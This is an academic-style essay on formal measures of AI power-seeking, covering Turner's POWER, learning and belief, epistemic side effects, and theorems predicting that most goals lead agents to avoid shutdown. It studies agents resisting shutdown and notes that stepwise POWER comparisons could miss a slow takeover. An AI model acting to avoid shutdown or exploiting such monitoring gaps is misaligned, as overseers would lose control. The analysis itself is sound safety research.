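Chance can still widen the set of outcomes the agent can guarantee. Before it tries the unreliable key, it can't guarantee any outcome in the hall, but it can once the key has worked. So the argument doesn't depend on the details of the POWER formula, and applies to any measure that counts whatever an agent's plans could bring about later as part of its power now.

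### What the argument assumes

Shah accepted that perfectly optimal agents are a limiting case, since nobody will build one. We should therefore ask how much of the argument still holds when its assumptions fail, starting with optimal planning.

Poor planning does not by itself produce an expected gain. Suppose that an agent tosses a coin for each move in the strip, and knows that it will go on doing so. It expects about 0.38 from cell 2. Its prediction error is about $+0.225$ if the coin sends it down and about $-0.225$ if the coin sends it up, so the average is again zero. An agent that estimates how well it *will* do, and predicts its own mistakes correctly, never expects to gain, however badly it pursues its goal. If we instead use the estimate of how well it *could* do, its mistakes show up as losses, because it passes up chances that it had.

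The assumption of correct beliefs matters much more. An agent that underestimates what it can achieve will keep finding that things go better than it expected. In Turner's reply to Miles, for example, someone opens a box that Turner thought he couldn't leave. An agent can also see its prospects improve when it learns something it hadn't counted on learning. Planning ability matters here too, because an agent that isn't clever enough to find the escape plan will probably underestimate its optimal value.

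But small errors allow only small gains. Suppose an agent's estimate of $V^*$ is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ in any state. With perfect estimates, the average prediction error would be zero or less. The two estimates that enter the actual error can add at most $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma\varepsilon$, so the agent's average gain per step is at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 0.038. The better an agent understands its situation, the smaller the average gain such a measure can detect. This is a problem for a designer who wants to detect power-seeking, because the agents that foresee the most could also do the most with their power.

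It also matters whose beliefs we use. Suppose someone in the corridor thinks the door is sealed. They give the planner a POWER of 0.5 while it is in the room, and 0.8 when they see it walk out. The observer has learned something about the planner, perhaps something alarming, but the planner's own estimate was 0.8 all along. Turner said in his reply to Shah that, in a sense, the agent always had the power, and what changes is that we realise it.

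The remaining assumption is that we compare the agent's power with its power at an earlier moment. Turner asked what we are comparing with when we think an agent is gaining power. The argument doesn't affect the definition of power-seeking that Turner and colleagues use, because that definition compares the available actions with each other. By that definition, even an agent that is never surprised seeks power when it walks into the hall instead of settling in the room. The argument also doesn't cast doubt on POWER as a measure of how much an agent could do from a given state. The planner's 0.8 is a good warning about what it could do, and we have it before the planner acts.

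An earlier moment can still be a sensible baseline for measuring losses. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which studies a person who takes advice from an artificial "oracle", measures disempowerment as the gap between what the person could have attained at the start and what they actually attain. It uses the person's single utility function instead of a distribution over goals, which also avoids the kind of false alarm we saw in the room. A person who freely settles on their favourite outcome loses 0.3 of POWER but nothing by the standard of their own goal. If bad advice leads them to a worse outcome, they lose by both measures.

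### What people mean by gaining power

Turner thought that Shah's argument applied to his formal definition of impact, under which an agent that is never surprised has no impact, but not to his conceptual proposal. That proposal was to penalise changes in power in the intuitive sense. He argued that we could still say an agent had gained power in this sense even if the world were secretly deterministic.

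Shah didn't think this intuition helped. If he were an optimal agent with perfect beliefs about a deterministic world, he would never say that his power had changed, even intuitively. He asked Turner for an example of something such an agent could do to change its power.

Turner suggested that power in the everyday sense depends on the opportunities that something of roughly human intelligence could notice and use. On this view, making a great deal of money increases an agent's power whether or not the agent is optimal. Measured by optimal value, an investor who can predict every share price and starts with a thousand dollars is already about as powerful as the billionaire they will soon become. By Turner's everyday standard, the investor starts with little power and gains a lot, because an ordinary person could do much more with a billion dollars than with a thousand. Turner admitted that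 the idea has some strange edge cases.

Shah objected that this makes the proposal depend on human judgement. If we can tell an agent to avoid what people would intuitively call a gain in power, we could just as well tell it to be nice, to follow norms, or to do what we mean. Each of these would solve the problem if we knew how to specify it. Turner thought power was a more promising target because researchers have formalised so many of our intuitions about it. Shah agreed that there was more hope of formalising power than niceness without referring to humans, but said his original argument would then apply again.

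I find this the most persuasive part of Shah's case, but a definition could still refer to a planner with limited abilities without referring to everything that people value. It would have to specify which abilities the planner has, which is a smaller job than defining niceness. Turner claimed only that the conceptual proposal was correct, and he thought this should make people only slightly more optimistic about using it to restrain a superintelligent agent.

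In a separate exchange about the newsletter, he was more pessimistic. He still thought the formal definition of power was correct, but the argument made him doubt that there is a clean formal version of "don't gain power". He suspected people use some rough heuristic to judge whether someone else is gaining power. Shah agreed, and suggested that anyone who still wanted a clean version might look at worlds with several agents, where an agent can't be "larger" than its environment and so can't have perfectly calibrated beliefs about what will happen.

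## What happens to measured power when an agent learns or is mistaken

The planner in the locked room has a POWER of 0.8 because it knows the code. Suppose instead that it doesn't know the code, that 1,000 codes are equally likely, and that the lock jams permanently after one wrong try. The door, the hall and the three outcomes beyond it are unchanged. Whether the planner now has less power depends on whether we let it choose its plan with full knowledge of the facts or only from what it believes.

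### Knowing the world and guessing at it

Let $w$ be one way the world might be, such as one in which the code is 143, and let $b(w)$ be the probability the agent assigns to it. Let $U_R(\pi,w)$ be the average reward per step from following plan $\pi$ in world $w$ when the goal is $R$, on the same scale as POWER. A plan may include conditions, such as "go whichever way the sign points".

*True-dynamics power* is the average over goals of the best that any plan could do in world $w$:

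$$T(w) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_\pi U_R(\pi,w)\Big].$$

This is POWER, calculated with the transition probabilities of $w$. *Belief-relative power* makes the agent choose the plan that is best on average over the worlds it considers possible:

$$B(b) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_\pi \sum_w b(w)\, U_R(\pi,w)\Big].$$

The first formula allows a different plan for each world, while the second requires one plan for all worlds. For one goal, the first corresponds to the value of 0.9 that cell 2 of the five-cell strip had when the agent knew which end gives the reward, and the second to the value of 0.45 it had when the agent didn't know. Turner's attainable utility belongs with the second formula, because *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* defines it using the agent's own model of the world.

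To compare the two measures, take any goal and any plan. In each world, the plan does at most as well as the best plan for that world. This remains true after averaging over worlds, whichever plan the agent picks, and after averaging over goals. Therefore

$$B(b) \;\leq\; \sum_w b(w)\, T(w).$$

If the agent's probabilities are correct, the right-hand side is its true-dynamics power on average, so belief-relative power can't exceed it.

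The inequality can fail in a single world. Suppose the planner knows the code but thinks there is an even chance that someone has sealed the door. It can try the door and, if that fails, settle for the outcome in the room, so its belief-relative power is halfway between 0.5 and 0.8, or 0.65. If the door is in fact sealed, its true-dynamics power is 0.5.

On average, though, the planner's uncertainty about the door does not reduce its measured power. Trying the door is the right plan for every goal that favours the hall, whether or not the door works, so the average of the two true-dynamics values is also 0.65. Uncertainty makes the two measures differ on average only when the best plan depends on which world the agent is in.

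### One try at a thousand codes

An unknown code is ignorance of this second kind, because each possible code calls for different keystrokes. In every one of the 1,000 worlds, some sequence of keystrokes opens the door, so true-dynamics power is 0.8 throughout. But the planner has to choose one sequence for all of them. Its best plan is to guess, which gives it the run of the hall one time in a thousand and leaves it with the outcome in the room otherwise:

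$$0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.5 = 0.5003.$$

A key that works by pure chance one time in a thousand would also give a belief-relative power of 0.5003. Its true-dynamics power would be the same, because no amount of knowledge would make the key work more often. So the gap between the two measures comes from the agent's uncertainty rather than from chance in the world, and it measures how much the agent would gain, on average, from learning everything relevant.

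How much power an agent loses through ignorance also depends on how easily it can find things out for itself. With 500 tries at the lock, the planner's belief-relative power would be 0.65. With unlimited tries it could work through all the codes, and at a discount factor close to 1 its power would be 0.8 even before its first try.

Now go back to one try, and suppose that the planner expects a 10% chance that someone will tell it the code. It can wait to find out before it uses the try. Its belief-relative power is now

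$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.5003 \approx 0.530.$$

| Situation | True-dynamics power | Belief-relative power |
|---|---|---|
| No message expected | 0.8 | 0.5003 |
| 10% chance of a message | 0.8 | 0.530 |
| Message arrives | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No message arrives | 0.8 | 0.5003 |

A message would raise the planner's belief-relative power by about 0.27, and silence would lower it by about 0.03. Since silence is nine times as likely, the average change is zero. This is conservation of expected attainable utility applied to learning. If the planner had been certain that the message would come, its belief-relative power would already have been 0.8, and hearing the code would not have changed it. The message does not change true-dynamics power, which does not depend on what the planner knows.

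### What free information is worth

The planner can't expect the message to raise its power on average, but it has more power if it can wait for the message (0.530) than if it must act at once (0.5003). The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who can look at free evidence before choosing does at least as well, on average, as one who chooses now, whatever their goal.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof. Let $g(k,j)$ be the value of choosing act $j$ when the evidence turns out to be $k$, multiplied by the probability of $k$. Then

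$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j).$$

On the left side, the person picks the best act for each piece of evidence, while on the right they pick one act for all of them. They could pick that same act on the left by ignoring the evidence, so the left side is never smaller. It is strictly larger if the evidence has some chance of leading to a better choice. The code and the door are useful only for the three quarters of goals that favour the hall.

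The earlier inequality between $B$ and $T$ is the special case of this result in which the evidence reveals everything. Frank Ramsey sketched a proof before Good did, in a 1920s manuscript note published as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

The statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information, or experiments. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) defined one experiment as more informative than another if it allows the statistician to do at least as well in every decision problem. He proved that this holds whenever one could imitate the second experiment by adding noise to the result of the first. He also proved the converse for two hypotheses. Others extended the converse to more hypotheses for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that does not require finitely many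 outcomes.

For example, suppose a sign in the strip points the right way four times in five. An agent can turn it into a sign that is right three times in five by reversing what it indicates at random one time in three. The more accurate sign is therefore at least as good for every goal, and it gives at least as much belief-relative power under any goal distribution. Observing nothing is the limiting case of adding noise, so free information never reduces this power.

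Many sources can't be ranked this way. If one note gives the code for the door and another gives the combination of a safe in the room, neither is a noisy copy of the other. Which note adds more power depends on how many goals require reaching the hall and how many require opening the safe.

### When learning can hurt

Good's argument assumes that looking at the evidence changes nothing else. Skyrms illustrates how this assumption can fail with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

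The person must also expect to use the evidence well. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes a captor is about to put a worm in their brain that will make them conclude the opposite of whatever the evidence supports. This prisoner has good reason to refuse free information.

Learning something can directly interfere with an agent's goal. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone who would enjoy a crime novel for its suspense but would rather read a biography if they already knew who the villain was. They are better off choosing between the books without knowing. Reward functions in a Markov decision process normally depend on the state of the world rather than on what the agent knows, so measures built on them leave out such goals. Adding the agent's knowledge to the state could include them, but learning would then change the state as well as the agent's beliefs about it.

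A stranger case from the same source involves a predictor and two boxes. If the predictor expected you to look out of the window, the black box contains \$1 and the white box nothing. If it expected you not to look, the white box contains \$2 and the black box nothing. You think each prediction equally likely. Without looking, you would take the white box, worth \$1 on average. The act of looking is itself evidence about the boxes, apart from anything you see through the window. It would convince you that the predictor had expected you to look, so you would take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents on average by your present estimate.

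The theorem also depends on how the agent reasons. Skyrms shows that it fails under evidential decision theory, which values an action by what the action is evidence for, as well as by what it causes. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it doesn't generalise to agents with imprecise beliefs, who might say only that a probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6. But *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends it to uncertain evidence, such as a blurred glimpse of the code, which only makes a claim more probable.

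The exceptions matter more for the theory of rational choice than for the locked room, where the planner has precise beliefs, reasons correctly, and gets the code from a message that affects nothing else. For agents like this, the possibility of learning can raise belief-relative power but not lower it.

### The materials science textbook

A commenter on Turner's proposal to penalise an agent for gaining power asked whether, if knowledge is power, learning would count as a forbidden gain. The commenter imagined an AI programmed to invent a better solar cell, which starts by learning materials science from a textbook.

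Turner replied that it depends on how much power the reading gains compared with other plans. The agent would weigh this gain against its task, so it could gain some power but would avoid gaining unnecessary power. His example of an acceptable plan is an agent reading a beginner's guide to paperclips and then making a few more paperclips.

Suppose the code to the door is printed in a book on the planner's shelf. If the planner knows this, its belief-relative power is 0.8 before it opens the book, and reading the book does not increase it. If the planner thinks there is only a 10% chance that the book contains the code, its power is 0.530, and reading the book does not change that on average.

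Turner told another commenter that the idea was to penalise only expected gains in power. If the baseline is the planner's power before reading, that penalty would be zero however much the planner learned from the book. His answer about the textbook avoids this problem by comparing plans with one another. A plan that includes reading the book leads to a power of 0.8, while a plan without reading it leaves the planner guessing, with a power of 0.5003. Under this comparison, reading the textbook is a gain in power, and a designer has to decide whether the solar cell is worth that gain.

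### Learning by thinking

An agent can learn facts from a textbook, but it can also learn by working something out. Suppose a note on the wall gives the code as the last three digits of $7^{99}$. The planner now has all the information it needs but hasn't yet calculated the code.

In the standard theory of probability, an ideal Bayesian agent assigns a probability of 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows, so its belief-relative power is 0.8 as soon as it reads the note. A person would reach 0.8 in stages, without observing anything new after reading the note. Every power of 7 is odd, which leaves 500 codes and a power of 0.5006. The last digits of the powers repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, so the code must end in 3, which leaves 100 codes and a power of 0.503. Finishing the calculation gives the code, 143, and a power of 0.8.

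Good used the term "dynamic probability" for beliefs that change through thought alone. Skyrms shows that the value-of-information result can still hold in this setting if the agent meets one condition. Roughly, if it supposes that thinking will leave it 70% confident of a claim, it must be 70% confident of the claim on that supposition. Its present confidence then equals its expected later confidence. The result requires no other assumption about the thinking, so the agent need not know what kind of insight to expect.

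If the planner meets this condition, thinking affects its power in the same way as waiting for a message. With a 10% chance of finishing the calculation in time, its power is 0.530, which then rises to 0.8 if it finishes or falls back towards 0.5003 if it doesn't. But to apply the argument to $7^{99}$, we have to let the planner give some probability to codes that arithmetic rules out, which an ideal Bayesian agent would never do. Skyrms's condition keeps the planner's later beliefs in line with its present ones without requiring it to be logically perfect.

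Both formulas also assume that the agent finds the best plan instantly. Anyone who can see a scrambled Rubik's cube and knows how its faces turn has all the facts needed to solve it, so both measures count the cube as solvable by that person, even if they would never manage it. Belief-relative power accounts for facts the agent lacks, but not for plans it hasn't thought of. Deliberately limiting the planner's abilities or weakening its beliefs would be one way to account for these too.

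### Overrating and underrating

So far the planner has been ignorant, but its probabilities have matched the facts. A mistaken agent requires a third quantity, which is what the agent actually achieves by following the plan that is best according to its beliefs. This achieved value can never exceed true-dynamics power, because the agent could have chosen the same plan with full knowledge. Belief-relative power can be higher or lower than the achieved value.

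| The planner's belief | The facts | Belief-relative power | True-dynamics power | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure the door is sealed | Door works | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Sure it can open the door | Door is sealed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sure of a wrong code | Door works | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The first planner underrates its power and never tries the door, while the second overrates its power and discovers its mistake when it tries. In the last row, both measures give 0.8, so comparing them would reveal no mistake, but the planner jams the lock and is left with whatever is in the room.

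False confidence can leave an agent worse off than ignorance would. Suppose that entering a wrong code opens a trapdoor and the agent then gets nothing. A planner with no idea of the code would almost never risk a guess, so it would achieve about 0.5. A planner that is sure of a wrong code would stay in the room only for the quarter of goals that favour the outcome there, which is worth 0.8 on average for those goals. For the other three quarters, it would enter the code and fall through the trapdoor. It would therefore achieve $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$, while estimating its own power at 0.8.

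Someone else can cause such a mistake without touching the planner or the door. Changing the code while the planner isn't looking is enough.

### Changing what others believe

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) gives a similar example, in which one person changes another's password and the other can no longer get into their account. The paper defines an epistemic effect as a change that a sequence of actions causes in agents' knowledge or beliefs. The effect is an epistemic *side* effect if the actor's objective didn't explicitly call for it. An agent can also lose knowledge while its beliefs stay the same. If you eat the cake in the fridge, the person who was saving it for after dinner still believes it is there, but no longer knows it.

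An agent can form a false belief without being lied to. In a talk also called *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith described a driver whose passenger tells them to turn right. The driver wrongly infers that the passenger has checked for cyclists, and hits one.

True beliefs can do harm too. Klassen and colleagues imagine Bob, who thinks that the mall is closed and that it would be safe if it were open. The mall is actually open, and there is a pandemic. When his virtual assistant tells him the mall is open, he goes and gets infected. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which concerns the average result calculated with Bob's own probabilities. He was right to welcome the information given those probabilities, but someone who knew about the pandemic could predict that the information would leave him worse off.

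Klassen and colleagues tested a remedy in a simulated kitchen. A robot cooks a meal and leaves, then a human comes in to do their own task. The human can't see into closed cupboards and hasn't watched the robot. When it finishes, the robot receives an extra reward proportional to the human's expected performance, averaged over the tasks and habits the human might have. The calculation uses what the human has observed to predict how they will act and the true state of the kitchen to predict the results, so it accounts for the human's mistakes.

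They compared this robot with one that ignored the human and one that assumed the human could see everything. The last robot protects roughly what true-dynamics power measures, which is what the human could do with full knowledge. The table shows the extra cost to the human, where each action costs 1.

| Situation | Robot that allows for the human's beliefs | Robot that ignores the human | Robot that assumes the human sees everything |
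|---|---|---|---|
| Human wants the dishes and will check both cupboards | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Human wants the utensils and will check both cupboards | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human wants the dishes and will check only one cupboard | 0 | Task fails | 0 |
| A sign warns of a wet floor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A cupboard contains expired food | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The first robot put everything back where the human would expect to find it, which took longer. The robot that assumed the human could see everything moved both the dishes and the utensils to the cupboard nearer the human. This was harmless when the human looked there first but added a step when they didn't.

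The difference is clearest in the last two rows. Both other robots knocked over the warning sign, and the human slipped. A human who could see that the floor was wet wouldn't have needed the sign, so a robot that assumes the human has full knowledge has no reason to protect it. Both robots also left a cupboard open, and the human saw the food inside, ate it and fell ill. The human's new belief that there was food in the cupboard was true.

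The experiments are small, and Klassen and colleagues wrote the human's possible policies by hand. They regard learning such policies from real people as an open problem. They also point out that standard logical models of belief are unrealistic because they assume people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Their robot has no reason to avoid creating a false belief that doesn't lower the human's expected reward, so it could leave someone misinformed about things irrelevant to the tasks it considers. Averaging over a wider range of goals would catch more of these cases, since a belief that is irrelevant to one task may matter to another.

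## When a comparison of power is informative

The kitchen robot in Klassen and colleagues' experiment only has to compare the results of its own options, such as walking round the warning sign or knocking it over, and not the human's prospects now with their prospects an hour ago. Turner and colleagues' theorems about power-seeking also compare the results of an agent's options, so they avoid the problem of the agent that foresees everything.

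### Comparing choices at one moment

A planner can settle for the one outcome in a room or go out to a hall with three outcomes, in which case the door locks behind it. Going out leaves it with 0.25 more POWER than settling for the outcome in the room, but both choices leave it with less POWER than it had before it moved.

This kind of comparison mainly detects choices that rule out later options. If the agent can undo each of two steps with one further step, the states they lead to differ in POWER by at most $2(1-\gamma)$, or 0.02 at $\gamma = 0.99$ (for rewards between 0 and 1). An observer who compared each step of a slow takeover with its alternatives might therefore find almost no difference in POWER, as long as the agent could still turn back. It would be better to compare the states that whole plans would lead to after a thousand steps.

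We can't predict what the planner will do from a difference in POWER alone, because the planner acts on its own goal. We also need to know that the action that keeps more options open is best for most goals.

### Swapping the rewards

Suppose the planner values the four outcomes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but we don't know which outcome has which value. There are 24 possible assignments. Settling is best in the 6 where the outcome in the room is worth 0.8, and going out is best in the other 18.

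Turner and colleagues illustrate the general argument with a small graph. From the start state, the agent can go left, go right or shut down permanently. The left side has an entrance and two further states, A and B. The agent can stay in A indefinitely, but has to return to A after each visit to B. The right side has an entrance and two further states, C and D, and the agent can stay in either C or D indefinitely. Once the agent leaves the start state, it can't go back or cross to the other side.

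If we relabel the states by swapping A with C, B with D, and the left entrance with the right one, everything the agent can do on the left corresponds to something it can do on the right. The right side's options therefore contain a *copy* of the left side's. The reverse is false, because the agent can stay in D but not in B.

Whenever a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping its rewards in the same way lets the agent collect on the right everything it would have collected on the left. The left side then has the rewards that used to be on the right, but offers fewer ways to collect them, so going right must be strictly better.

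This swap pairs every goal that favours left with a different goal that favours right. In some pairs, both goals favour right. For example, suppose a patient agent gets a reward of 1 in B, 0.6 in C and nothing elsewhere. It can spend only half its time in B, so going left gives an average of 0.5 per step and going right gives 0.6. After the swap, the agent gets 1 in D and 0.6 in A, and going right is still better.

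According to the theorem, at least half of the permutations of any goal distribution make going right optimal at least as often as going left. A permutation rearranges which states get which rewards. The result holds at every discount factor, but it requires that the agent can reach the states on each side only by choosing that side at the start. A matching theorem shows that going right also tends to seek more POWER, provided that going left never leads back to the start.

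"At least half" allows for ties. A goal that rewards just one of the graph's eight states has eight permutations, of which three favour left, three favour right and two favour neither. The theorem also compares only two actions at a time. Most permutations rank right at least as high as left, and most rank left at least as high as shutting down, but these need not be the same permutations, so it doesn't follow that most rank all three actions in that order.

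Exact copies are hard to find in larger worlds, but Turner and colleagues prove a less demanding theorem for agents that care only about long-run average reward. It depends only on the number of states or cycles in which an agent could end up, not on what happens on the way. Shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else, so if the agent could end up in several other places, most permutations make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In *Pac-Man*, for example, dying immediately leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others reachable.

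### Where the argument fails

A forum commenter described a world that fits the story about power but not the theorem. Five states lie in a row, and the last one is shutdown. At each step, the agent can only stay where it is or move to the next state. The table gives the figures for a patient agent when each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| State | POWER | Share of goals for which moving on is optimal |
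|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1/2 |
| 5 (shutdown) | 0.50 | none |

Staying in state 1 keeps more POWER than moving on, but moving is optimal for most goals because the agent's favourite state is probably further along.

Turner replied that the theorem requires the two actions to lead to separate sets of final states. Here the sets overlap, because an agent that stays for now can still move on later. The theorem correctly predicts that, for most goals, the agent will end up in one of the first four states instead of the fifth, but an observer can't infer from this what the agent will do next.

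In a similar case in Turner and colleagues' appendix, one action leads to a place with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a place with a POWER of 2/3. For rewards drawn as in the table, the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most goals. POWER measures the average value over goals, while predicting the agent's action depends on how many goals favour each one.

The commenter's wider complaint was that the paper gave no simple description of the worlds it covers, and Turner agreed that it needed a clearer one. Chance causes particular trouble, and the paper warns that irregular randomness can make its conditions hard to satisfy. If a ghost in *Pac-Man* moves at random, a living player can't guarantee reaching any particular final state, because the ghost's position is part of the state. Dying, however, leads to one final state with certainty. No relabelling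 can match a certain result with an uncertain one, so the options of staying alive don't contain a copy of the options of dying. People may still be right to expect a player to avoid the ghosts, but they can't cite the theorem for it in this version of the game.

### What the observer doesn't know

The average over goals is useful for prediction only to someone who knows less about the goal than the agent does. If we knew that the planner wanted the outcome in the room, we would expect it to settle, no matter how many outcomes were in the hall.

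Partial knowledge of what the planner values also affects the prediction. Suppose an observer thinks there is a probability $q$ that the designers succeeded in making the planner value the outcome in the room at 1 and all others at 0. If they failed, the observer treats each outcome's value as an independent uniform draw. The probability that the planner goes out is then $0.75(1-q)$, which is below one half when $q$ is greater than one third.

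The ranking by POWER reverses at a lower $q$. Under the observer's distribution, settling leads to a POWER of $0.5 + 0.5q$ and going out leads to $0.75(1-q)$, so settling leads to more when $q$ exceeds 0.2. At $q = 0.25$, settling leads to the higher POWER (0.63 against 0.56), but the planner is still more likely to go out. Turner and colleagues point out that if the distribution contains only the goal of being shut down, shutdown itself has the highest possible POWER.

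The theorem also applies to a single known reward function. Of the 24 ways to arrange the planner's four values, 18 favour going out, even when we know which arrangement is the real one. But the other 23 then no longer help us predict what the planner will do. They still give a designer a rough idea of how easily a mistake in specifying the goal could change what the agent does.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that a claim about "most" permutations of the rewards doesn't clearly bear on how an agent will behave. The claim is irrelevant to the agent's own choices, because an agent maximises the reward it expects and doesn't consider what it would want if the rewards were rearranged. It matters to an outside observer only if the designers could easily have produced one of the other arrangements. Thorstad thinks this needs an argument, because designers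 choose rewards with some care.

He gives the example of someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values of these actions rank another action above helping her. That gives us no reason to expect a person with even moderate moral understanding and motivation to harm her. The example works because we already know something about people's goals. How far it applies to an artificial agent depends on how much we know about the agent's goals, and we can't learn that from the theorems.

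Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some permutations are more likely in practice than others. They reply that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but counting permutations doesn't show how hard such a function is to find.

### Agents that don't optimise

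The swapping argument doesn't require the agent to plan optimally. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, summarise a later theorem by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli about *retargetable* decision procedures. A procedure is retargetable from one set of actions to another if permuting the rewards can redirect its choice from the first set to the second. If there are $n$ separate ways to redirect it whenever it favours the first set, at least $n$ times as many permutations favour the second set as favour the first.

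For example, a *satisficer* picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. Suppose the planner in the room is satisfied with anything worth at least 0.5, and two of its four outcomes qualify. In half of the 24 arrangements, both are in the hall, so the planner is certain to go out. In the other half, one is in the room and one is in the hall, so it is equally likely to settle or go out. No arrangement makes it more likely to settle than to go out. Even a planner that always chose the worst outcome would go out in 18 of the 24 arrangements.

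By contrast, a planner that copied a person who always settles would do the same thing whatever its goal. So a tendency to keep options open comes from being easy to redirect towards different goals, and an agent can have that tendency without planning especially well.

Turner also extended the theorems to agents that see only part of the world, provided their goals concern what they observe. The results then depend heavily on which features of experience a goal can distinguish. For example, suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of ten steps, and one button turns a lamp red while the other turns it green. Before the first press, the agent can disconnect the lamp, which then stays dark whichever button the agent presses.

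| What the goals are about | Distinct results, lamp connected | Distinct results, lamp disconnected | Share of permutations that favour staying connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp's colour at the end | 2 | 1 | at least 2/3 |
| The whole sequence of colours | 1,024 | 1 | at least 1,024/1,025 |
| The presses as well as the colours | 1,024 | 1,024 | no tendency |

The shares in the first two rows include ties. Turner found the same pattern in an example with a grid of pixels. The agent's control over the lamp is identical in all three rows. In the last row, a goal can value any sequence of button presses for its own sake, and the agent can carry out every sequence even with the lamp disconnected. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal must therefore still make an assumption about what kind of goal it has.

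### Goals that come from training

Krakovna and Kramar consider agents whose training has already ruled out many goals. They call a goal *training-compatible* if it makes the agent's behaviour during training optimal. In the video game *CoinRun*, for example, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end are both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

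Suppose the trained agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and none of the states it can reach from there appeared in training. Rearranging the rewards of these states leaves its behaviour in training unchanged, so every resulting goal is still compatible with that behaviour. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting makes carrying on optimal, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other repeatedly. With $n$ such states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals, which is three quarters for three states, as in the room.

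This result requires rewards that are never negative and a discount factor high enough for repeated visits to count. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones. The random choice is the hardest assumption to accept, because the *CoinRun* agent learned one of two goals closely tied to what it had done in training, even though countless other goals were compatible. Krakovna and Kramar call for work on how likely their assumptions are to hold.

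Turner later added a more basic warning to some of his own work on these theorems. He now considers it a serious misconception to treat a reward function as a specification of an agent's goal. In his view, reward in training often acts more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the system. A system rewarded for reaching coins need not have either coins or reward as its goal.

This warning applies to any inference from "most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown" to "most trained systems will avoid shutdown", but not to the theorems about planners that work out their actions from a stored goal. Supporting that inference would require finding out whether changing the reward redirects what a system learns to do. Turner suggested testing this in simulated environments by training agents on a variety of reward functions and seeing how easily their behaviour follows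 the reward.

### Options that can't be ranked

A completely ignorant observer can compare two positions only if one of them clearly offers more. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* examines the limits of such comparisons. It defines a "random agent" as an expected utility maximiser whose utility function comes from a distribution that meets three conditions: every rearrangement of utilities among outcomes is equally likely, no assignment of utilities is ruled out in advance, and the agent is almost certain to care about something.

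The paper then compares positions by the lotteries over outcomes that each makes available. One set of lotteries lies "strictly inside" another if one can take any lottery in the first set, shift a little probability between any two outcomes, and still have a lottery in the second.

| The first position offers more in the sense that ... | A random agent choosing between them ... |
|---|---|
| it makes available every lottery that the second does, and others | is more likely to choose the first |
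| the second position's lotteries lie strictly inside its own | almost certainly chooses the first |
| it makes available a relabelled copy of the second position's lotteries, and others | is at least as likely to choose the first |
| a relabelled copy of the second position's lotteries lies strictly inside its own | is more likely to choose the first |

Survival roughly fits the first row, because a living agent could get whatever would happen after its death by doing nothing, and it can get other results too. But most real choices add some options and remove others, and then perhaps none of the four comparisons applies.

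The paper proves that no definition of power can fill all the gaps. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to one half, leaving each of the others with a probability of one sixth. The table shows the agent's highest achievable expected utility in each position.

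| The agent's goal | Strike one out | Favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Average over independent uniform draws | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An easily pleased agent mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. A random agent could have either kind of goal, and the three conditions don't determine which is more common. So no ranking that covers every pair of positions can always match what random agents are likely to choose. POWER avoids this problem by fixing a distribution over goals. With uniform draws, it assigns the two positions exactly equal power, which would be a poor guide to the choices of an agent known to be easy or hard to please.

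How we divide the world into states also affects the comparison. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If the planner could choose among three outcomes in the hall and nine in Dreamland, then with independent draws Dreamland would be optimal for three goals in four. The counting argument used to predict resistance to shutdown would therefore imply that most agents would choose Dreamland.

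Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. They could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all these dreams are much alike and value them similarly. But then they would need to know how agents value states, and could no longer rely on counting. Or they could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers could solve the shutdown problem by teaching agents about Dreamland.

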